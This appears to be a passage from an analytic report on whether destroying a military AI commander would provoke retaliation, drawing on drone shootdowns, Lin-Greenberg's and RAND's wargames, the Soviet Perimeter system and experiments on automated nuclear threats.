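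Price is also a poor measure of how serious a loss is. Lin-Greenberg writes that an MC-12, a small crewed surveillance plane, costs $17 million. An assessor that used only price would rate the loss of the Global Hawk as nearly eight times as serious as the loss of an MC-12 with four people aboard. People can make the same mistake. Esper wrote that Trump fixated on the cost of the drone and wanted to hit something worth more, "like an accountant keeping the books". But Trump eventually asked how many people would die, which software with only two inputs could not have taken into account.

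### Other drones, and one crewed jet

Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace in October 2015, and a crewed Russian jet a month later. Russia publicly ignored the first incident and took no visible action, according to Lin-Greenberg. After the second, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria but did not attack Turkey itself. The World calls the two incidents "a grim A-B test". The comparison is rough because the jet was worth far more than the drone, and one of its crew and a marine in the rescue party died. Russia may also have been responding to both shootdowns, not just the second.

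In December 2016 a Chinese navy boat took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea off the Philippines while the crew of an American survey ship, the Bowditch, was trying to recover it. The Pentagon called the drone a clearly marked American vessel and demanded its return. China said its sailors had picked up an unidentified object to keep it from endangering ships, and gave it back five days later. The two governments could settle this quickly because the drone was cheap and intact. Returning a captured AI commander would settle much less, since the captor could have copied its software.

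On 14 March 2023, two Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea. The United States said the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and one struck its propeller, forcing its operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia said its pilots had not touched the drone and that it lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. American video showed a fighter releasing fuel as it approached and, later, a bent propeller blade, but the picture cut out at the moment of the collision. American officials thought the harassment was deliberate and the collision probably accidental. If they were right, a system that had to label the whole event "intentional" or "unintentional" would mislabel either the collision or the harassment. The United States protested, the two defence ministers spoke by telephone, and American surveillance flights continued.

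About twenty drones crossed into Poland on the night of 9 September 2025, during a large Russian attack on Ukraine, and Polish and allied aircraft shot some of them down. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything in Poland, while Belarus said jamming had sent drones off course. Trump suggested it could have been a mistake. Polish leaders insisted it was not, partly because there were so many drones. Twenty drones would be very unlikely to stray independently in one night, but jamming can send a whole group off course at once, so the number is weaker evidence of intent than it seems. Poland requested consultations with its NATO allies under Article 4 of their treaty, without invoking the collective defence clause, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border.

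The United States has twice shot down, or said it shot down, an Iranian drone near one of its ships. In July 2019 it said that the USS Boxer had destroyed one, but an Iranian military spokesman denied any loss, saying that all of Iran's drones had returned to base (Fortune, 2019).

The nearest parallel from 2026 came on 3 February, when an American fighter shot down an Iranian drone approaching the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. Iran did not visibly retaliate, and the two governments held talks in Oman that same week. The United States and Israel still attacked Iran at the end of the month, so restraint over the drone did not mean that the wider crisis was under control. Axios' *Two months, two tracks* (2026) connects the decision to attack with the nuclear negotiations, and its timing with a regular meeting between Iran's supreme leader and his aides.

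### Why governments held back, and how far to trust the pattern

No owner visibly responded with lethal force to any of these seven drone losses. Lin-Greenberg uses wargames with national security professionals to test two reasons why losing a drone should provoke a weaker response than losing a crewed aircraft: the owner has less need to weaken the rival's forces to prevent further harm, and the loss causes less anger. Only the second reason clearly applies to an AI commander. Destroying one might kill nobody but leave a hundred drones without direction, which would give the owner a strong military reason to hit back at whatever destroyed it.

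Seven cases are also very few. Even if they were a random sample and the true chance of a lethal response were 35 percent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. A handful of leaders also made all the decisions. Bolton wanted the 2019 strike to go ahead, and if the decision had been his, the shootdown of the Global Hawk would probably have started a war.

The sample is also not random. States send drones where they are prepared to lose them and keep crews out of those places. The side that shoots also chooses its target. If Hajizadeh was telling the truth, Iran picked the drone because it expected a weaker response. The cases therefore show what happens when both sides have already treated a machine as expendable. They provide little evidence about what would happen if a state lost a machine that it considers essential and keeps well behind the front.

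Restraint may also encourage further attacks. Adam Kinzinger, a Republican congressman, argued after the cancelled strike that there had to be "a cost to Iran". If a rival learns that destroying drones has few consequences, it may destroy more of them, until it hits something the owner will not accept losing.

In February 2018, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace from Syria, then sent jets to attack its control vehicle at an air base in Syria. Syrian air defences shot down one of the jets, whose two crew members ejected, and Israel responded by bombing about a dozen Syrian and Iranian targets. All of this happened within a day. The control vehicle was much more like the armoured truck with an AI commander than any of the lost drones were, but the fighting widened only after Syria had shot down a crewed jet.

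## Wargames with human players

Governments chose where to send the seven lost drones and which aircraft to shoot at, so nobody can say how the owners would have responded if the same attacks had hit crewed aircraft. A wargame avoids this problem because the organiser can write one crisis, change a single fact and compare what different players do. Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist, used this method to compare the loss of a drone with the loss of a crewed plane, while a RAND game explored what happens when machines make some of the decisions. Neither game included the destruction of an AI commander, so both apply to that case only by analogy.

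### Seven teams and one missile

*Game of Drones* (2019) describes wargames that Lin-Greenberg ran at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in autumn 2017 with 28 people who had military experience. Half the players had worked in air defence or with drones. He randomly divided the players into seven teams, each playing the planning staff of an American air operations centre. The teams had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander, and note-takers recorded what they said.

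The crisis involved a border dispute between two invented countries, Katunia and Dakastan. Dakastan was an American ally. A Katunian missile shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 Liberty, a small crewed plane, and that the four people aboard had died. The scenario was otherwise the same for all seven teams.

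All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended a military strike, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend a strike anyway, the chance that random assignment would give exactly those three the crewed plane is 1 in 35. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although seven teams are too few to show how large the effect is.

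The teams that lost a drone still responded. One moved its reconnaissance flights back from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another planned to threaten sanctions, escort future drones with fighters and warn Katunia that it would use force next time. A third raised the alert level of American forces and sent another reconnaissance flight. The fourth organised a show of force near the disputed region. Only one team considered recovering or destroying the wreckage, and only if it would be easy.

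Even the three teams that lost a crew limited their strikes. One chose aircraft hangars because hitting them would weaken Katunia without killing many people. Another chose a single missile site and planned to attack it from Dakastan's airspace. The third planned to attack whatever forces got in the way of recovering the bodies. Two of the teams sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this was dangerous and broke international law.

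### Lower cost and less anger

Lin-Greenberg had predicted this result because a drone is a smaller loss, above all in lives, and losing one causes less of the anger that makes people take risks to get revenge. The discussions support both explanations. All three teams that lost a crew talked about weakening Katunia's forces, and two talked about punishing it. The teams that lost a drone did neither. They made jokes instead, and one player suggested sending Katunia a bill for the Predator. But every team mostly discussed practical consequences, so the smaller loss probably did more than the lack of anger to restrain the players.

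One of Lin-Greenberg's predictions was that the teams that lost a drone would worry little about looking weak, but three of the four did worry about it. They thought Katunia might attack again, perhaps hitting a crewed aircraft next time. They wanted to deter it and believed they could do so without a strike.

A weakness of the comparison is that the aircraft differed in value as well as in the number of people aboard. A Predator cost just over $4 million, about a quarter of the price of an MC-12, and one player called it "a mostly disposable asset". Lin-Greenberg notes that the teams that lost a crew never mentioned money, which suggests that the deaths mattered most to them. But the experiment does not show how a team would have responded to losing an uncrewed machine that it considered indispensable.

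Governments can also hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed aircraft. During the Cold War, the United States generally refused to acknowledge its lost drones, even after rivals displayed the wreckage. It could not deny the loss when North Korea shot down a reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 Americans, and it responded with a large military mobilisation.

### When the pilot survives

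Lin-Greenberg checked the result with a survey of 158 American military officers. Each officer read about the loss of either a drone or a crewed aircraft and chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited airstrike on the missile site. In different versions of the crewed scenario, the pilot died, was a prisoner or had been rescued. On average, officers chose stronger responses to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone, even when the pilot survived.

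His doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint* (2019), gives detailed figures for 78 officers and 1,609 members of the American public. In this version, a rival shot down either a crewed U-2 reconnaissance plane or a Global Hawk drone in international airspace.

| Loss | Officers choosing a show of force or airstrike | Officers choosing an airstrike | Public choosing a show of force or airstrike | Public choosing an airstrike |
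|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| U-2, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| U-2, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Global Hawk drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Among the officers, the difference between a rescued pilot and a drone is only three people, with 19 in each group, and could easily be due to chance. The difference among the public, with about 400 people in each group, is much too large to be due to chance.

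Lin-Greenberg suggests that people see an attack on a crewed aircraft as proof that the rival was willing to kill, even if the pilot survives, because they attribute the survival to luck. If he is right, a system that counts only deaths would misjudge how its own side will respond, because it would treat an attack on a drone as equal to an attack on a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued. Similarly, if a missile destroyed an empty truck parked beside an occupied barracks, the owner might respond to the risk the attacker took with the soldiers' lives.

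The survey also suggests that restraint weakens when the drone is valuable. Four of the 19 officers who read about losing a Global Hawk, which costs far more than a Predator, wanted an airstrike. But the survey also differed from the wargame in that the officers answered alone and chose from a list that included an airstrike, whereas the teams had to devise their own plans and defend them to each other.

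McDonald and Walsh (2020) identify another problem with surveys of this type in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*. They argue that researchers may have overstated how much drones increase public support for using force. Leaders choose weapons to suit the conflict, so a person who reads that a drone was involved may assume the conflict is minor. Their argument concerns starting a fight rather than retaliating, but it could apply here too. Some respondents may have been calm about the Global Hawk because they assumed an important mission would have had a pilot.

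### More willing to shoot

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that restraint may encourage attacks on drones, and reports that he demonstrated this in another wargame. His dissertation contains a survey on the same point, in which an armed aircraft approached a coalition base in the Middle East and did not answer radio calls. When the aircraft was a drone, 20 of 39 officers would have shot it down, compared with 4 of 39 when it was crewed and behaved the same way.

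The officers also interpreted the two aircraft differently. Of those who faced the drone, 59 percent cited its hostile intent or the need to defend against it to explain their choice, compared with 36 percent of those who faced the crewed aircraft. One officer thought the crewed aircraft might have radio problems. A drone can lose its radio link too, but the officers seem to have been less willing to assume an innocent explanation for its behavior.

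These figures show how drones could lead to more confrontations than crewed aircraft, even if people respond more calmly to each loss. If we treat the officers' answers as probabilities, the chance that a rival shoots down a drone approaching its base, and that the drone's owner then responds with a show of force or an airstrike, is about 19 percent (0.51 × 0.37). For a crewed aircraft whose pilot dies, it is about 8 percent (0.10 × 0.81). This calculation combines two different scenarios, so the exact percentages are only illustrative.

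Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones will make confrontations more frequent but unlikely to escalate. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation, uses a mathematical model of two major powers in conflict over a third country. It concludes, by contrast, that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving a state's chances of success, reducing the economic costs of war and increasing the political benefits of fighting.

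He names other limits. Players in a game face no real consequences and may take more risks than they would in a crisis. All of his players were American and had military experience, so elected leaders or officers from other countries might decide differently. Nobody played Katunia, so no team had to deal with a reply to its plan. He also expects restraint to weaken if a state loses so many drones that its operations suffer, which would happen sooner to a state with a small fleet.

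### RAND's game of "thinking machines"

People made every decision in Lin-Greenberg's games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes a game in which people shared the decisions with AI. In the scenario, which Wong explains in the interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China was the dominant power in a future East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four countries had AI and autonomous systems. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

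The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published a summary of the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. This had little effect, because China's carriers were not very modern.
2. The United States and Japan held large exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set the missile defences on their ships to full autonomy. China only watched.
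3. China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and used AI and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port. It sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The two allies decided that this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
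6. China launched a full-scale missile attack on the American and Japanese fleets, damaging them and causing casualties. The fleets withdrew beyond the range of China's missiles, and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said that it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers next.

China could see its attacks on the cargo ship and the aircraft as low-risk because they killed nobody, but they led its opponents to sink a submarine with people aboard. This was inadvertent escalation, since China does not seem to have expected that response. It also fits Lin-Greenberg's warning about repeated losses. The allies responded to the sinking of the uncrewed ship by sending forces to hunt submarines, but did not kill anyone until they had lost uncrewed aircraft as well.

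In the wargame, the United States and Japan relied mainly on uncrewed forces, while China's ships and submarines had crews. When the allies wanted to retaliate for an attack on their machines, the obvious target was a crewed submarine. A response in kind may be impossible if the other side has few uncrewed systems to attack.

Wong said the deaths changed the game. Before play began, the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. She also said the machines escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage.

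RAND attributes some of the inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems, but in the sequence above, misunderstanding seems at least as important. The Americans had plenty of time to think about the single destroyer and still did not understand it. The first deaths resulted from a decision by the United States and Japan, on whose side people made most of the decisions. The game also had no comparison version in which people made China's decisions too, so it cannot show how much of the escalation the machines caused. The game is better evidence that such a sequence is plausible than that machine speed would usually produce one.

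### Autonomy as a signal

To signal resolve, RAND's players changed how much autonomy their systems had, as the United States and Japan did with their missile defences. Other military commitments rest on similar reasoning. If a ship will fire automatically at anything that threatens it, an opponent cannot hope that the ship's captain will hesitate.

The practical problem with this signal is that an opponent cannot see a software setting the way it can see a ship move closer to an island. If the crew announces the setting, the opponent has to decide whether to believe it. If nobody does, the ship becomes more dangerous without deterring anyone. Once the setting is on, the captain also has less chance to recognise a mistake or a harmless approach.

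The opponent's software may also miss the signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis. Suppose the state that destroyed the armoured truck then moves its ships ten kilometres back from the coast. A human officer might see this as an attempt to end the fighting, but software trained to recognise preparations for an attack could classify it as ships taking up firing positions.

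According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's summary, RAND found that escalation was less likely, and mistakes less damaging, when people made the decisions and the forces in the field were machines. The most dangerous combination was machines making decisions for forces made up largely of people. In the wargame, the United States and Japan mostly had the safer arrangement and China the more dangerous one, but China kept the initiative and won. A government that has people make the decisions may therefore come under pressure to hand them to machines once it starts losing.

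### Time to decide

The two games' results are consistent with each other. Lin-Greenberg's players stayed calm about a lost machine when people decided how to respond. RAND's game suggests that delegating decisions to machines can leave people no time for a calm response.

Each team in Lin-Greenberg's wargames had thirty minutes, which gave players time to object to using force but did not guarantee that their teammates would listen. On one team that had lost a drone, a player asked whether they should escalate to deter Katunia, and an army officer replied that they did not want to start a war. On a team that had lost a crew, an officer who worked in cyber operations repeatedly argued against using force straight away, but his teammates overruled him. The teams that had lost people still chose to strike.

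Missile defence sometimes requires a machine's speed. If a ship detects a missile 30 kilometres away flying at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 100 seconds, which leaves the crew little time to discuss whether to shoot it down. But the decision to attack whoever launched it can usually wait until the ship is safe. A navy could let software intercept missiles and still require a person to approve any strike on the launcher. This would preserve much of the restraint in Lin-Greenberg's games, as long as the launcher was not about to fire again.

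Horowitz (2026) lists speed among the ways AI could cause escalation, along with miscalculation by machines, accidents and the bypassing of human "firebreaks", the points at which people can stop a conflict from growing. Slowing a system down would not fix all of these. For example, a delay alone would not correct an AI's mistake about which country to strike.

### Later games

No published study up to December 2026 appears to have repeated Lin-Greenberg's wargame with new players, or adapted it to test the loss of an AI commander. A useful version would need many more teams. If 20 percent of teams would strike after losing a drone and 60 percent after losing an AI commander, the study would need more than 20 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, or roughly 180 people with four players to a team.

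Other games have covered related subjects. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had 107 national security experts play through a crisis between the United States and China in order to compare them with language models. Keating (2026), a journalist at Vox, took part in a Hoover Institution game in autumn 2025 in which American congressional-style staffers and China specialists played senior Chinese officials. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, he uses the game to illustrate how an AI-enabled defensive system could drive a crisis out of control. The scenario was scripted, so the game is weak evidence of how likely this is.

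The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a game about Taiwan that is more relevant to the loss of a valuable machine. The people playing the US National Security Council told China that they considered its attack on an uncrewed American satellite an act of war. They also sent escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, but they decided against using force to defend two groups of small Taiwanese islands, and China eventually backed down. The players did not respond with all-out war, so a system that automatically turned the label "act of war" into a plan for attack would have done something they did not want.

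### Whether the restraint extends to an AI commander

Only one of Lin-Greenberg's two explanations, the lack of anger, clearly applies to the destruction of an AI commander, and only if the attack neither killed anyone nor came close to doing so. The AI's owner might also be able to keep the loss secret, which would reduce public pressure to retaliate.

The argument that states show restraint because a drone is a small loss applies much less well to an AI commander. Destroying one could harm a state's operations as much as the repeated drone losses that Lin-Greenberg expects to weaken restraint.

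One of his players, an army officer whose team had lost the Predator, said that if they had lost "an extremely sensitive aircraft", they could have sent in special forces or carried out a strike. This is only one remark, but it suggests that he was calm because of what the team had lost, not simply because nobody had died.

In another RAND wargame, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) report in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, players used robotic combat vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often as bait. But a trade magazine's article on a RAND game with such vehicles, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Armored combat vehicles experts seek to determine if expensive unmanned tanks are too expensive to lose* (2021), raises the question of whether robots might become too valuable to risk. An army might treat its machines differently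 depending on their role, sending a robot tank forward to draw fire while keeping the AI that directs the tanks as far from danger as possible.

The best evidence that an attack on a military AI may not lead to retaliation comes from the opening of RAND's East Asia game. An American cyberattack cut off a Chinese carrier from Laoshi, the AI that supported its commanders, and China did not respond by attacking American forces. This is closer to the loss of an AI commander than any of the drone shootdowns. But the carrier could operate without Laoshi, so China had lost little. If the crew had depended on the AI to aim weapons or detect incoming missiles, the same attack could have looked like preparation for sinking the ship.

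The most important factor is how much the owner depends on the AI commander at that moment. Officers may need time to find out whether a backup has taken over, and an automated response could begin before they know.

This danger may be greatest in states that fear losing their nuclear forces. Horowitz argues that the less confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to integrate AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. Such a state would have the strongest reason to see the loss of an AI commander as the start of a larger attack, and might already have given up the time it needed to check whether that was true.

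## Perimeter: a Soviet system for judging whether command had been destroyed

*Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes interviews in which nearly all the former officials said they had believed during the Cold War that the United States was preparing to strike first. A few warheads on Moscow might have killed everyone with the authority to order retaliation, leaving the missile crews without orders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter to get a launch order to the missiles after the leadership was gone. The system went on duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012).

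Perimeter was built for nuclear retaliation and contained no AI in the modern sense, so it is only an analogy for the loss of an AI commander. But its designers had to decide in advance how a military force should tell that its commander had been destroyed, and what the force could then do on its own.

### How it worked

The best recent account is by Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. He relies largely on a book by Colonel Valery Yarynich, who had worked on Perimeter himself. The procedure had five steps:

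1. In peacetime, the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces, set up a conference call. It probably included the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they sent a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything.
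3. The General Staff then waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After that the leaders could order a launch or decide against one.
4. The preliminary command also gave a reserve command post the authority to order a launch. The post could use it only after confirming nuclear explosions and establishing that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.
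5. The order could then travel by command missile, a rocket that transmitted it directly to individual silos and bypassed every headquarters in between.

According to Barrett's RAND study *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, the sensors measured light, radioactivity, seismic shocks and air pressure. Lost contact with Moscow counted as evidence only together with these signs, so a severed cable alone was not enough, even in a crisis.

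According to Barrett, an official in a hardened bunker made the final decision, knowing little beyond what the sensors and dead communication links indicated. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might have assumed a single nuclear explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. Nobody outside the system knows whether the crew of the reserve post was free to make the same choice.

### How automatic it was

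Perimeter is often called the "Dead Hand", which suggests a machine that would have fired the missiles with nobody alive to approve it. Blair (2014) likewise describes an apparatus that "automated retaliation". Former Soviet officials disagreed about whether an automatic trigger was ever deployed. General Danilevich said they had explored one, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped developing it. Several others said the armed forces did deploy the trigger but would have switched it on only in a crisis.

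The best evidence against a fully automatic system is a 1985 Soviet document, which Podvig (2006) published in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*. Its author, Oleg Belyakov, ran the Communist Party's department for military industry. He complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. Under the proposal, leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and notified the adversary. Belyakov probably would not have lobbied for such a system if the Soviet Union already had one.

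Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leaders and that Soviet forces never operated in this mode. A document from 1985 cannot rule out a later change, but it is better evidence than officials' memories of a secret programme.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Podvig uses "Perimeter" for the command missiles, while Barrett uses it for the whole arrangement of sensors, bunker and missiles. People also use "automatic" to describe either the delivery of a launch order or the decision to send it. Podvig accepts that the order could launch missiles from their silos without any action by local crews. Delivery was automatic in that sense, but somebody still had to decide to send the order.

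### Why a commander is an unusual target

Units that lose their commander may soon have no orders and nobody to ask for new ones, unlike a tank crew that sees another tank destroyed.

They also have reason to fear that worse is coming, because an attacker planning a large offensive will want to destroy the other side's command first. Perimeter's designers reduced the risk of misinterpreting silence by also requiring signs of a nuclear explosion, which very few other events resemble and nobody causes for a minor purpose. The owner of the armoured truck has no such sign to look for, because a single missile and the first minute of an invasion would both produce the explosion and loss of contact that the truck's backup software registers. A more useful second condition would be something a lone strike does not produce, such as simultaneous attacks on several headquarters.

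Destroying a commander may also remove whoever could order a halt. If American missiles had killed the Soviet leadership, the crew in the reserve post might have been able to hold back a launch, but it had no authority to negotiate a ceasefire. In the case of the truck, both governments may want to stop after the first missile, but the drones still flying towards the ships have lost the link needed to recall them. An attacker who wants to keep a conflict small therefore has a reason to leave the opposing commander alone, even when it is an easy target.

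If command is destroyed, what subordinate units do depends on instructions they already have. According to Blair, American presidents gave some generals and admirals the authority to launch nuclear weapons under certain conditions, while the Soviet leadership rejected such delegation as incompatible with centralised control. Perimeter still came close to delegation, though Soviet leaders had to grant the authority anew in each crisis. British prime ministers write letters to the commanders of missile submarines, who open them only if they conclude that the government has been destroyed.

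The choice is just as difficult for drones. If every drone lands when it loses contact, an opponent can ground a hundred of them by hitting their commander with one missile. If they carry on, their orders go out of date. A drone that continues at 100 km/h for ten minutes before turning back covers about 17 km, which may be enough to reach the other state's ships. If the drones have permission to attack whoever destroyed their commander, their software has to identify the attacker, probably with less information than the commander had. The safest instruction is probably to fly home by a route that leads away from the opponent, although this gives the opponent a strong incentive to attack the commander.

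### Command systems that serve two purposes

Perimeter served only nuclear retaliation, but many modern command and warning systems support both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. In *Escalation Through Entanglement*, Acton (2018) argues that an opponent could start a nuclear war by attacking such a system, even if it only meant to win a conventional battle.

His main example is the American early-warning system, whose satellites watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional ones and help defences intercept them. China or Russia would therefore have a good reason to attack the satellites in a conventional war, which would leave the United States less able to detect an incoming nuclear attack.

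Acton describes three ways this could lead to nuclear use. The oldest idea is crisis instability, in which a state uses its nuclear weapons first because it fears it is about to lose them. He adds "misinterpreted warning", in which the victim believes that the attack on its warning system is preparation for a nuclear strike. The third is the "damage-limitation window", which he also adds. Here the victim may think a nuclear strike is unlikely, but it sees that it is losing the systems it would need to intercept missiles or destroy launchers if one came, so it acts while it still can.

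Barrett imagines a war in Ukraine in which NATO aircraft bomb Russian command posts to dislodge Russian troops. Russia's leaders conclude that NATO is trying to take away their option of using short-range nuclear weapons, and they regard that as grounds for a nuclear response. NATO's planners had not expected this reaction, so the escalation would be inadvertent.

An AI commander could create the same problem and make it harder to see. Suppose the AI in the truck directs drones and air defences and also supplies missile-tracking data to its owner's nuclear command. If the other state destroys it to stop the drones, the owner also loses part of its warning of a nuclear attack. An opponent usually has some idea of what a radar or a satellite is for, but it cannot tell from the outside which tasks a piece of software performs. The owner could add a nuclear task overnight with an update, and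 the attacker might then cross a nuclear threshold without knowing it existed.

If the owner could protect the truck by announcing that it has a nuclear role, the owner would have an incentive to say the same about all its command posts, and its opponent would soon stop believing it. Running the two tasks on separate software in separate places would be safer, though it would require some duplication.

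Acton warns that a state may also mistake cyber espionage against its warning systems for an attempt to disable them. An intruder needs much the same access to copy an AI commander's plans as to switch the AI off, and the owner may detect the intrusion long before learning its purpose.

### Objections to the entanglement argument

Many specialists doubt that a nuclear war would start this way. In *Entanglement*, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov think the danger is real but report a deeply rooted belief among politicians and military experts, including Russian ones, that escalation would be deliberate. On that view, leaders would use nuclear weapons because they were losing a war, and the loss of one command post would matter little.

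Entanglement also existed during the Cold War, when nuclear and conventional systems shared locations (Peczeli and Bahney 2021). No nuclear war followed, but this is weak evidence that entanglement is safe, because the superpowers never fought the kind of conventional war Acton has in mind.

Soviet planning suggests another objection, that a state confident it can retaliate has no need to hurry. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government in that position can lose its warning system and still wait to see whether any warheads arrive. This answers the concern about crisis instability well, but only partly answers the one about misinterpreted warning. It does not address the damage-limitation window, because a state that waits gives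 up the chance to limit the damage. The original argument therefore still applies to a state with secure nuclear forces if its plans depend on destroying the other side's missiles before launch.

### Experiments with automated nuclear threats

Belyakov wanted to notify the adversary because a secret machine cannot deter anyone. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction* (circulated in an earlier version in 2025 as *Out of the Loop*), tested whether announcing such a machine makes a nuclear threat more believable. As with a ship set to fire automatically, the idea is that a computer would carry out the threat even if doing so were suicidal. Leaders who hand over the decision can no longer back down, like a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

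British participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI launches automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has issued the order and, in the automated version, that the system is on.

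Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line and said whether they would support crossing it. They also estimated the chance of a launch by mistake. In the first two studies, each person read only one version of the threat. The members of Parliament (MPs) read both, in random order.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 members of the public | About 1,060 members of the public | 117 MPs |
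| Date | September 2023 | February 2024 | October 2024 |
| Perceived chance of launch if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% for both threats |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of a mistaken launch | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

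The second study dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. This weakened the contrast between the two threats but made it more realistic, since a real system might let someone override it.

Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the MPs, though the MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Even in the first study, 42 to 47 percent of participants supported crossing the line, so an automated threat was far from certain to succeed.

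Participants in the experiments were also told that their own intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real opponent might lack that confirmation because, as with the ships in RAND's wargame, it cannot simply look at a software setting. In the experiments, Russia was using the threat to protect an invasion. They did not test a threat to retaliate automatically for the destruction of a command system, so the results apply to that case only by analogy.

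A threat deters only if crossing the line seems more dangerous than respecting it. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a mistaken launch by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not, so the added risk of a mistake gave NATO no more reason to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident could still encourage the target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then turns the system off. If the system stays on, the target has a reason to disable it by attacking the command system that the threat was supposed to protect.

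### Deterring an attack and responding to a false one

Some Americans, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin in War on the Rocks, have argued for a system like Perimeter. Supporters point out that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders less time to respond. The United States and China agreed in late 2024 that AI should not have authority over nuclear weapons, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, but Russia has made no such pledge.

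Automatic retaliation is dangerous because it also responds to attacks that never happened. Suppose that in a hundred crises, an opponent would attack a state's commander five times if a person had to approve any retaliation and three times if retaliation were automatic, but the automatic system would also retaliate once by mistake. Automation would then prevent two attacks but cause the state to start one war itself. It would also commit the state to retaliate for the three remaining attacks, including any that its leaders would have preferred to let pass. If the commander is a truck with a backup, automation is a terrible choice. If the attack would have killed the whole government, the choice is less obviously bad, but the mistaken war would be nuclear.

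Perimeter reduced the risk of a mistake by requiring two signs at once, explosions and a loss of communication links, but this works only if the two have separate causes. Suppose that during a crisis there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the explosion sensors give a false alarm, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the communication links fail at the same time for an unrelated reason. Both would happen in one crisis in 10 million. But if whatever sets off the sensors also cuts the links, the chance is 1 in 10,000.

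Barrett gives an example of such a common cause. During a crisis, terrorists explode a nuclear weapon in Moscow, which sets off the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The official in the bunker sees that every condition for a launch has been met and has an hour to decide whether to fire at the United States. The sensors worked perfectly, but they could not identify who caused the explosion. Perimeter checked whether the Soviet command had been destroyed, but its design assumed who the attacker was. That was reasonable when only a few countries had nuclear weapons and one of them was the obvious suspect. An AI commander's owner could seldom reasonably assume who was behind a missile or a cyberattack.

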